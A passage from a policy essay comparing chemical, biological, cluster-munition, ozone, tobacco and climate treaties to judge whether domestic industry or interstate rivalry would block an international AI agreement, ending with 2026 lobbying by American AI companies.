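The chemical and biological weapons treaties both ban weapons that many armies considered unreliable, but only the chemical treaty has regular inspections. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare the two treaties with three other arrangements to draw lessons for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members, and its organisation can send inspectors to any of them. The biological treaty relies on governments to report on themselves, which failed to reveal a secret Soviet weapons programme that defectors eventually exposed.

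American chemical manufacturers helped negotiators work out inspections the industry could tolerate, then campaigned in the Senate for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Drug companies, by contrast, worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues point out that when the United States rejected a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, it gave the protection of proprietary information as one of its reasons.

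This is moderate evidence that industry can determine how much inspection a country accepts. The two decisions came only four years apart, but different presidents made them, and biological weapons are much harder to detect because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ. The American government also feared that inspectors would see its defences against biological attack. The same trade-off between transparency and security makes other arms control difficult.

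The chemical weapons treaty also gave companies a reason to want their countries to join, because members may not trade certain chemicals with countries that stay out. India joined at the start despite its conflicts with Pakistan and China, declared a stockpile it had previously denied having, and finished destroying it in 2009. If it had refused to join, its chemical exporters would have lost business. An AI treaty could similarly allow members to sell advanced chips or cloud services only to one another.

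### Brazil and cluster munitions

Brazil is a good place to look for the influence of arms makers because it has no major enemy. It did not sign the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some of these bombs fail to explode on impact, then kill civilians years later. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*, the treaty, like the ban on landmines, came from a group of willing states after talks in the UN's Convention on Conventional Weapons had failed.

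Avibras, which makes the ASTROS rocket launcher and has sold cluster rockets for it abroad, was the company with the most obvious interest. Human rights organisations later found remains of Brazilian cluster rockets in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was fighting. But ASTROS can fire other kinds of rocket, so a ban would have removed one product without closing the company's main business. Avibras has also had repeated financial problems and depends on Brazilian government contracts, so it would have struggled to stop a government that wanted to sign.

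The defence ministry had its own reasons to keep Brazil out. ASTROS is the army's most important rocket system, and Brazil has defended cluster munitions as a useful deterrent. The ministry also wants to maintain a domestic arms industry so that Brazil doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. It therefore had reason to protect Avibras even if the company never asked. The ministry and the company probably both kept Brazil out, with the ministry's support mattering more, although no public record shows how the decision was made.

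Officials also had a respectable public argument, that the UN convention was the proper place for negotiations and that the treaty's definitions discriminated against countries with simpler technology. The ban doesn't apply to a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can pick out a single target, and has electronic systems that destroy or disable it if it fails. These criteria exempt a German artillery shell with two guided submunitions, but not Brazil's cheaper rockets. German industry could keep some of its most advanced products while the German government took credit for the ban.

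Brazil's decisions on other weapons make the industry explanation more convincing. Brazil had stopped making anti-personnel landmines by the time a treaty banned them in 1997, and it joined that treaty. It still made cluster munitions when a treaty banned them in 2008, and it did not join. It has no large industry in fully autonomous weapons, and it was one of the first countries to call for a treaty on them. Brazil had no major rival at any of these times, so rivalry can't explain the difference. However, the comparison covers only three decisions, and the same pattern would appear if the army cared more about cluster munitions than about landmines or autonomous weapons.

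### Votes on autonomous weapons

Since 2013, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place mostly under the UN's Convention on Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so any one country can block them. Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows 73% favour banning killer robots* reports that 30 countries had called for a ban by late 2019. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed urgent talks on a binding treaty that would keep human control over a weapon's critical functions.

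Supporters then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Its disarmament committee approved a first resolution in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In 2024 the result was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and in 2025 it was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolutions asked for reports and further talks and did not ban anything. Of the seven rising powers, only India voted against the first resolution. The United States supported the earlier resolutions but voted against the 2025 one.

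| Country | 2023 vote | 2024 vote | Security problem | Arms makers with most to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | For | The United States and Taiwan | Large state-owned groups |
| India | Against | Abstained | China and Pakistan | Mostly state-owned firms and laboratories |
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Armed groups and conflicts near its borders | Private and state-linked drone makers |
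| Brazil | For | For | No major rival | No large producer of autonomous weapons |

The table fits both main explanations. The three countries that hesitated have serious security problems and growing industries in military drones or robots, while Brazil has neither. China's vote in 2024 is also less of a concession than it appears. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so Chinese arms makers would lose very little from the ban.

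India said that the UN convention was the right forum and that a binding treaty would be premature. Other governments have raised similar doubts. Rosert and Sauer's *How not to stop the killer robots* lists questions about whether autonomous weapons need rules, why governments should act now, and whether anyone could verify compliance. These objections are plausible, but a government that wanted to protect its arms exports would also have good reason to raise them.

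In *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), Ondřej Rosendorf looks for general patterns in states' support for a ban, which he treats as a response to military innovation. He concludes that there is an "asymmetry in preferences" between states. He expects it to be extremely difficult to bring in the countries that matter most, including Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, if campaigners keep insisting on a prohibition. All four have serious adversaries and are also major arms exporters, so their reluctance doesn't show whether security concerns or export interests matter more.

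A test of the industry explanation would have to separate the effect of threats from that of export earnings, for instance by comparing countries that face similar threats but earn very different amounts from weapons exports. Rosendorf's more recent work is on public opinion instead. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a survey experiment in several countries, in which he and three colleagues studied how the type of adversary and the risk of hitting the wrong target affect public support. Stop Killer Robots' global poll found 61 percent of people opposed to the weapons, but public opinion may have little influence on these decisions because a typical voter cares much less about the issue than a drone manufacturer does.

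### Declarations on responsible military AI

Support for the declarations from three international summits on military AI has fallen. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed the more detailed "blueprint" from Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

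India endorsed neither of the first two texts. Turkey endorsed a separate American declaration on military AI, launched in 2023, but China, India and Brazil did not. Brazil has put more effort into a treaty than into voluntary principles.

All of these texts are voluntary, so arms makers had little to fear from them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave a realist explanation in A Coruña, describing a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. China refused to endorse the blueprint in Seoul, but it doesn't seem to have objected to all of the content. The blueprint called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle China accepted with the United States two months later.

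### Possible blockers in Turkey and India

Turkey's best-known drone maker, Baykar, has the motive and the connections to oppose a strict treaty. It earns most of its revenue abroad and has sold its TB2 drone to more than 30 countries. The company is private, but its chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, is married to a daughter of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Such family ties are among the informal forms of representation that Moravcsik describes, and they could give Baykar more influence than a lobbying campaign would.

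There is no public evidence that Baykar has used this influence against limits on autonomous weapons, and it may not have needed to. The armed forces and the foreign ministry have their own reasons to protect the industry, since Turkey has used armed drones heavily against Kurdish militants and in Syria, and supplied them to partners in Libya and Azerbaijan. A ban on fully autonomous weapons also wouldn't stop sales of the TB2, because a human operator decides when it fires. It could do more damage to future products, such as the unmanned jet Baykar is developing.

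India's main arms makers are less independent than Baykar. The state owns a majority of Hindustan Aeronautics and Bharat Electronics, and runs the defence research laboratories. Industry also has a formal role in planning. In 2018, the defence ministry set up a task force on military AI under Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata group. Its recommendations led to a council and an agency for military AI. In 2022, the ministry presented 75 newly developed AI products for the armed forces.

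These firms and laboratories could advise officials that a treaty would be premature, and the officials would struggle to check that advice, as their predecessors struggled to check Bhabha's estimate. But India also faces a rival, China, that is developing similar weapons across a disputed border. That rivalry alone would be enough to explain India's vote against the first UN resolution, so blaming the arms makers without evidence of what they asked for would be speculation.

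### Human control in American and Chinese statements

The United States and China have twice agreed on a principle about military AI. The first was the November 2024 commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) calls this a signed agreement, but it appeared in each government's account of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima, not in a treaty.

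Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after their governments announced a separate dialogue on civilian AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on CNBC, using Trump's term "SI" for AI. According to Rediff (2026), he said humans should always be involved in military decisions made by SI, and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA, an American state-funded broadcaster, points out that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

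| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi |
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | Military decisions more generally |
| Human role | Control | Involvement, with no autonomy for "major" actions |
| Record | Both governments' written accounts | Bessent's interview, with a vaguer Chinese account |
| Verification | None announced | None announced |

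The second understanding covers far more decisions but may require less human control over each one. A commander who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", and nobody has defined a major action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's army wants AI because it could speed up decisions, so any rule that slowed people down would remove part of the benefit.

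Arms makers lose almost nothing from either statement, because they can sell a system with an approval button as easily as one without. The statements therefore don't show whether industry would resist a stricter rule. The second statement also didn't end the dispute over chips, since Bessent said in the same interview that Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Werbach expects cooperation to be much harder on cyberattacks and persuasive AI, because neither country is likely to give up abilities it can use against the other.

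### When the state owns the arms maker

When the state owns the arms maker, it is very hard to tell apart the two main explanations for opposing a treaty, commercial interest and national security. A treaty that cancelled a Chinese missile or an Indian combat drone would reduce the income of a company the government owns and buys from, and would also weaken the armed forces. An official who objected might have either loss in mind, and might not distinguish between them.

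When tension with China rises, India has more reason to buy weapons and its manufacturers have more orders to protect, so security concerns and industry interests would both strengthen resistance to a treaty at the same time. The manufacturers' engineers often advise the government on what a rival can build and whether inspectors could detect it. They could exaggerate the danger of signing, but they are also among the few people able to judge it.

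Even an export sale may be government policy. Iran Watch, an American project that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, notes that Chinese state-owned companies help carry out programmes such as Military-Civil Fusion, which uses commercial technology to strengthen the arms industry. If a state-owned company sold a controlled component abroad, outsiders could blame the company's greed or the government's strategy, and both explanations could be correct.

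Compensation helps to identify the obstacle when a private company stands to lose, but it is less useful when the company is state-owned. Money can replace the company's lost sales but not the army's lost weapon. If the government refused despite compensation, security would look like the obstacle, although the company's managers might also be resisting to protect their careers and status, as the scientists in Abraham's enclave could.

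A more promising test compares limits on exports with limits on a country's own forces. An export limit costs the manufacturer money but usually leaves the armed forces about as strong as before. A limit on the country's own weapons weakens its forces but spares much of the manufacturer's income if it may still sell abroad. A government that accepts limits on its own forces but rejects export limits is probably protecting its industry, while one that accepts only export limits is probably more worried about its rivals. China's promises on missiles fit the latter pattern, because it gave up some foreign sales but kept expanding its own arsenal. If Turkey accepted strict rules for its own drones but refused any limit on Baykar's exports, that would be fairly good evidence that the company was the obstacle.

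Private AI companies can disagree with their governments more openly. In 2026, Anthropic had a public dispute with the Pentagon, which objected to the limits the company wanted on how the American armed forces used its models. An Indian defence laboratory or a Chinese missile company could hardly take such a position in public, so we should expect to see fewer disagreements in those countries even if many exist. As AI developers take on more military work, their interests may become just as hard to separate from those of the state.

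## What ozone, tobacco and climate agreements show

Companies' influence on treaties is easier to see when their products have little military value. Refrigerants and cigarettes don't make one country's army much stronger than another's, so a government that stays out of a treaty on them probably isn't acting from fear of a rival. The ozone treaty is a particularly useful example because China and India refused to join at first, then joined after winning money and other concessions.

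### Why China and India refused

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. These chemicals destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the production and use of CFCs and some related chemicals. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay the cuts by ten years, but the treaty's promise of subsidies and technology for them was vague.

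By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). Both countries had invested in the industry throughout the 1980s and would have had to write off much of that money if they gave up CFCs. The World Bank (2014) describes Chinese producers and users as geographically scattered, fast-growing and increasingly profitable, with few competitive alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals. Western companies such as DuPont were best placed to sell substitutes.

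The businesses that used CFCs had as much to lose as those that made them. About two-thirds of India's CFC users were small or informal firms, and many feared a phase-out would bankrupt them. A spokesman for China's environmental agency admitted that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that the country would keep making CFCs.

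Both governments also thought the treaty unfair. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 percent of its CFCs. India especially feared depending on substitutes that its own companies couldn't make, and some Indian critics called the whole project green imperialism.

China and India were able to hold out because their refusal could have wrecked the treaty. Pfluger cites projections that growing demand in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would raise CFC production to double its 1986 level, even if all four kept to the delayed timetable. Few developing countries have that much bargaining power in an environmental negotiation.

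### The bargain of 1990

In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London and created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries for the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. According to Dialogue Earth, the members also agreed that developed countries would eliminate CFCs during the 1990s and developing countries would do so ten years later. The developed countries also promised to take every practicable step to transfer the best substitutes on fair terms.

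The fund's first budget was $160 million for three years. Its members agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, and everyone understood that this meant mainly China and India.

Staying out of the protocol was also becoming expensive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. The ban then extended to finished goods listed in an annex to the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), including refrigerators and air conditioners. A Chinese refrigerator maker that sold abroad would have lost many of its customers if China had stayed out.

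India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, announced in London that she would urge her government to join the Montreal Protocol, one day after China made a similar announcement (Los Angeles Times, 1990). China formally joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Seventeen countries joined in the year after the London meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

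China has received the most money. A World Bank project, *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, provided $350 million from 1997. The fund granted China $265 million in 2011 to cut its use of HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that first replaced CFCs (IISD 2011), and committed up to $385 million in 2013 to end their production by 2030. These three grants alone total up to $1 billion. By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the fund for all countries and it had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

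### What changed their minds

China had several domestic groups that wanted to join once the money was available. Pfluger describes exporters who needed foreign markets, scientists worried about the ozone layer, and an environmental agency that expected to gain staff and authority by managing the fund's projects. India had almost no such groups. Its environment ministry considered the phase-out costly and unpopular, its scientists preferred to work on local pollution, and its small businesses didn't want to change. India joined anyway, so it is better evidence than China that compensation and trade restrictions can overcome industry's resistance.

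It is harder to say whether China and India joined because of a change in what companies would lose or because the terms became fairer. The London deal offered money to firms, but it also acknowledged that rich countries had caused the problem and gave developing countries an equal share of the votes on how to spend the fund. Both the industry explanation and the explanation based on unequal terms predict that the two countries would join after such a deal. The realist explanation doesn't explain why they joined, since their security hadn't changed.

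The timing suggests that the expectation of money mattered more than money already received. In 1999, years after China and India had joined the treaty, the fund agreed to pay $150 million to close China's CFC production and $82 million to close India's. Before that, Indian companies had good reason to feel cheated. India Environment Portal's *The phase continues* reports that India had expected about $2 billion and received just over $10 million, while industrialised countries restricted the CFC exports of its four producers. By the time Down To Earth published *The road ahead*, India had received about $40 million. It stayed in the treaty throughout, perhaps because leaving would have exposed it to the trade bans.

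The fund also came to attach conditions to its payments. Under the 2013 agreement, China had to retire idle factories as well as working ones, and couldn't switch the funded plants to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty doesn't control (IISD (2013)). Inspectors would verify each stage before the fund released more money, according to UNEP (2013).

China and India no longer bargain together. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits another group of refrigerants, HFCs, because they warm the climate. China accepted a freeze in 2024, while India insisted on 2028 and got it. Yang's *Growing Apart* traces the split partly to the two countries' different development strategies. Rivalry doesn't explain it well, because India's later timetable also covers Pakistan.

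The donors' commitment may be weakening. Estimates of what developing countries need for 2027–29 range from $1.23 billion to $1.692 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that $335 million of the new total is carried over. A country that accepts limits in return for long-term payments risks seeing the payments shrink after it has closed its factories.

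### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

China officially stopped producing CFCs for ordinary uses in 2007, but someone later began making one of them, CFC-11, again. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that world emissions of the chemical had risen by about a quarter since 2012.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) located much of the source. Matthew Rigby and colleagues took air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan and used wind models to trace the gas back to its origin. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, which was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Most of the rise came from Shandong and Hebei, the two provinces whose officials had protected polluters during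 the clean-air campaign.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 companies in ten provinces that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, an HCFC that had become scarcer because China was phasing it out too. Chinese authorities then inspected foam makers and shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 the region's CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

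Small foam makers couldn't have kept China out of the treaty, but they were able to violate it for several years without Beijing stopping them. There is no good evidence that China's leadership approved. The quick fall in emissions suggests that the government could have stopped the violations earlier by looking harder or punishing violators more severely. In one case listed by the Ozone Secretariat, a Chinese company that disguised an export of restricted chemicals lost the goods but was fined only 700 yuan, about $100.

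Compensation did not prevent any of this because it went to the factories that existed at the time and gave nobody a reason not to open a new one. An AI agreement that paid DeepSeek or Alibaba to accept limits would have the same weakness if another company could start training large models in secret five years later.

### Cigarettes in China and Indonesia

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005, requires members to put health warnings on cigarette packs, restrict advertising and protect people from smoke. China ratified it in August 2005, even though the Chinese state owns China National Tobacco Corporation, which makes over 40 percent of the world's cigarettes. China's tobacco industry generated about 1.5 trillion yuan (more than $200 billion) in taxes and profits in 2023.

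The corporation shares its leadership with the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, the agency that regulates it. Agency officials were part of the delegation that negotiated the treaty, and later of the group of ministries responsible for implementing it. The industry therefore had less to fear from ratification than a private company would have, because it could expect to help decide how the treaty would be implemented.

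China's tobacco monopoly used its position to keep health warnings on cigarette packs weak. The WHO tobacco treaty says that warnings should cover at least half of a pack's main surfaces and must cover at least 30 percent. The monopoly and China's quality-control agency chose 30 percent for the rules that took effect in 2009, and left out pictures, which the treaty recommends but doesn't require. At a 2008 meeting of the treaty's members, a Chinese delegate had argued that ugly pictures would insult the famous mountains and rivers shown on Chinese packs.

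The monopoly also sets prices. When the government raised the cigarette tax in 2009, the monopoly absorbed the increase and smokers paid about the same. After another tax increase in 2015, it raised prices and sales fell, so the finance ministry can make the monopoly raise prices if it insists. Beijing and some other cities have banned smoking in indoor public places. The government drafted a national ban in 2014, but it stalled. The share of Chinese adults who smoke fell only from about 28 percent in 2010 to 24 percent in 2022.

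Indonesia took part in negotiating the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control but has never signed it. Its cigarette makers are mostly private, and the American company Philip Morris International has controlled one of the largest, Sampoerna, since 2005. Cigarette taxes provide roughly a tenth of the government's tax revenue, and the industry claims that some six million people depend on it for work. The health ministry has favoured joining the treaty, but the industry and trade ministries have resisted.

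The industry also has powerful allies in parliament. In 2009, a clause calling tobacco addictive disappeared from a health law after parliament had passed it, and officials restored it only after a public outcry.

| | China | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco treaty | Ratified in 2005 | Never signed |
| Main cigarette makers | One state monopoly | Private firms, some foreign-owned |
| Industry's main route of influence | The monopoly is also the regulator | Sympathetic ministries and members of parliament |
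| Warnings on packs | Text only | Pictures since 2014 |

Indonesia's refusal to join the tobacco treaty, which its cigarette makers fear, is some of the best evidence that domestic industry can keep a rising power out of a treaty. No rival country would gain if Indonesians smoked less, so strategic competition doesn't explain the refusal. Indonesia has also signed most of the AI summit texts and joined WAICO, so it isn't unwilling to join international initiatives in general. It may well refuse an AI treaty too if a large Indonesian industry ever stands to lose from it. However, tobacco tax revenue gives the finance ministry its own reason to resist the tobacco treaty.

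The bottom row of the table shows that a country's treaty membership can be a poor guide to its policies. Indonesia has not joined the tobacco treaty but has required graphic warnings on cigarette packs for over a decade, while China has joined and still does not require them.

Brazil's ratification of the tobacco treaty suggests how a government can win approval for an agreement that an industry fears. Brazil is one of the world's largest exporters of tobacco leaf, and growers in the south, backed by the industry, delayed ratification in the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty in October 2005, after the government promised to help farmers move to other crops and declared that the treaty would not prohibit tobacco growing. The government made its promise to the growers because they were blocking the vote, and Putnam thought side payments should go to such groups.

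### The dispute over climate policy

The usual view of climate agreements applies Olson's reasoning to countries. It holds that each country does too little because it would rather free-ride on the others' emission cuts than pay for its own. Like realists, people who hold this view see the main obstacle as one between states, but they think countries are motivated by saving money rather than by fear.

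Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that the evidence for the free-riding theory is weak. They think climate policy depends mainly on conflict within each country between groups that would gain from it, such as wind turbine makers, and groups that would lose, such as coal companies. They tested two of the theory's predictions against policy data, archives and interviews with political insiders. The first is that governments match each other, cutting emissions more when others cut and relaxing when others relax. The second is that governments do very little until a treaty stops free-riding.

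Aklin and Mildenberger found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing or whether a suitable treaty was in place. For example, Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990 and Norway did so in 1991, before there was any climate treaty.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that the standard models of free-riding imply neither prediction, so the tests can't tell us whether the theory is right. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two countries, and each unit of emission cuts gives both of them a benefit of 10. A country that cuts *a* units pays *a*²/2, so its payoff is

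10(*a* + *b*) − *a*²/2,

where *b* is the other country's cut. The country does best by cutting 10 units, because beyond that point another unit costs it more than 10. The other country's choice makes no difference to this. But if they could bind each other, both would do better by cutting 20.

| Situation | Country A cuts | Country B cuts | Payoff to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 10 | 150 |
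| B stops cutting | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Binding agreement | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| A breaks the agreement | 10 | 20 | 250 |

Free-riding halves the cuts in this example. Yet both countries act without a treaty, and A carries on unchanged after B stops, so both of Aklin and Mildenberger's tests would suggest that free-riding wasn't a problem.

Aklin and Mildenberger stood by their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), whose title puts the burden of proof on defenders of the free-riding theory. That is fair, because a theory that predicts neither reciprocity nor inaction has to predict something else that researchers can observe. But a lack of evidence for free-riding is a weaker result than evidence that domestic conflict explains policy instead. The two theories are also compatible, since coal companies may decide how much a country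 is willing to do on its own, while free-riding stops it from doing more.

Using data on about 200 countries from 1990 to 2024, Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries pass more climate laws after others have passed more. After Joe Biden won the American presidency in 2020, other countries' chance of passing a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of about 12 percent over the period. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 made no clear difference. If countries were mainly free-riding, they should have done less after Biden's victory.

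Melnick suggests that governments learn from each other. A country that spends heavily on green policy shows that it expects the policy to be worth the money, which encourages others to follow. This encouragement can outweigh the temptation to free-ride, though it doesn't remove it. He doesn't claim that his correlations prove cause and effect. Cheaper solar panels or recovery spending after the pandemic, for example, could have led many countries to act at once.

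*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, a University of Chicago working paper, also finds signs of reciprocity. It calculates that other countries have together pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 times the cuts that the United States has. This is weaker evidence of reciprocity than it seems, because the United States produces only about an eighth of the world's emissions. If every country had independently pledged the same percentage cut, the ratio would be about seven.

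### The same problem of inference in AI

China's 2023 rules for chatbots would pass both of Aklin and Mildenberger's tests, because Beijing adopted them without a treaty and while the United States had no comparable law. But the rules are very weak evidence about whether rivalry holds Chinese regulation back. They mainly serve the Party's interest in controlling political content, which Beijing would want to do whatever Washington did. Fear of a rival would affect only limits that aren't worth accepting unless the rival accepts them too, such as a cap on training runs.

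A better test would compare two rules that cost companies about the same, only one of which is worth adopting alone. Strict security against model theft protects a country even if no other country adopts it, while a cap on training mostly doesn't. A government that imposed the security rules over its companies' objections but refused the cap would probably be worried about other states. If it refused both, its companies would be the more likely obstacle.

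Rivalry could matter a great deal for AI even if free-riding matters little for climate, because a country that breaks a pause in training might gain a military lead. A country that leaves emissions cuts to others only saves some money. Melnick's learning effect might also work in AI, if a government restraining its own developers convinced other governments that the danger was real. But a rival might equally see that restraint as a chance to catch up.

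### How far the ozone model reaches

The ozone agreement was cheap because producers could replace the chemicals it restricted. DuPont and other producers first said that alternatives would be too expensive, then developed them fairly quickly, and few consumers cared which chemical their refrigerator used as long as it worked. Nobody can offer AI developers a safe substitute that does everything a dangerous frontier model would do. A narrower AI agreement might come closer to the ozone case, for example by banning only certain capabilities and letting companies sell everything else.

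The ozone fund could also calculate what it owed, because it paid the difference in cost between the old technology and the new one, which engineers can estimate for a foam factory. The profits an AI company would give up are much larger and far less certain. A developer that believed it had a 1 percent chance of earning $10 trillion would want $100 billion to give up that chance, about 19 times what donors have pledged to the fund since 1991. The developer might sincerely believe this and be wrong, and the government compensating it would have no good way to check.

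Military value is the other large difference. Armies used halons, chemicals related to CFCs, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but ending halon production didn't change the balance of power. Frontier AI might change it, so the ozone model is more promising for Brazil or Indonesia than for China.

Trade restrictions would carry over to AI fairly well while a few countries control the supply of advanced chips and countries outside the agreement can't make their own. The methods for detecting violations carry over badly, because a secret training run leaves nothing in the air. CFC-11 drifts across borders, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure it without China's permission, though they still took years to find the source. KT Press reports a similar unexplained gap today between countries' reported emissions of another gas, HFC-23, and the amount in the atmosphere. An AI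 agreement would depend much more on inspectors whom the host country admits.

Tobacco may be the closest guide to how China would carry out an AI agreement it had signed. China's tobacco monopoly complied with the letter of the tobacco treaty by using the weakest pack warnings the treaty allowed. If the developers who help write China's AI standards also wrote its tests for dangerous capabilities, they could make those tests as weak as the AI agreement allowed.

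## Whether industry helps to create the rivalry

Several American AI companies argue that regulation would help China win, an argument that cigarette makers can't make about measures to reduce smoking. If this argument persuades officials, companies are creating some of the fear that realists take for granted, so industry interests and rivalry aren't fully separate obstacles to an agreement. Rivalry could also strengthen industry interests, since measures against a rival can create companies that profit from keeping those measures in place.

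The United States is the best place to study whether industry helps to create the rivalry. It has most of the leading developers and controls the supply of advanced chips, so a rising power would have little to join if the United States stayed out of an agreement on frontier AI. American companies also have to disclose their lobbying, and they disagree with each other in public.

### The split among American companies

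On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. He wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit", or at least to promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him and asked the US government to help coordinate a slowdown. Eleven days later, both men spoke to the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

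Huo (2026), in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, reports that Nvidia and Meta argued against excessive regulation and did not support a coordinated slowdown. Nvidia's reasons are probably commercial, since it sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down.

The companies also spend money on opposite sides. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog group POGO, counts about $7.5 million of federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia between July and September, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The separate figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) add up to only $5.79 million. The companies use different accounting methods, so comparisons between them are rough. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026)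 reports that Meta spent more than any other big technology company.

Much more money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", has raised $125 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million of that, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Public First Action, an opposing group, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) covers Meta's plans for state elections.

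| Company | Coordinated slowdown | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | Election spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For | $2.11 million | $40 million to Public First Action |
| OpenAI | For | $1.53 million | $25 million from its president and his wife, as individuals, to Leading the Future |
| Nvidia | Against | $2.15 million | No political action committee of its own |
| Meta | Against | $5.9 million | $65 million announced for two groups of its own |

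Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The opponents of regulation do have more money, but not all of it, as Anthropic's donations show. At OpenAI, Altman calls for restraint, while Brockman has funded candidates who oppose it. In September the Brockmans reportedly withdrew a promise to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

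It's unclear how much influence the election money bought. Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who supported AI regulation, lost his race for Congress after a group funded mainly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him. But in November most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays a WIRED report. Republicans generally did badly in that election, so those defeats don't show what voters think about AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, thinks the spending was meant to frighten lawmakers away from the subject, which could work even if the group's candidates lose.

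### Why Washington refused

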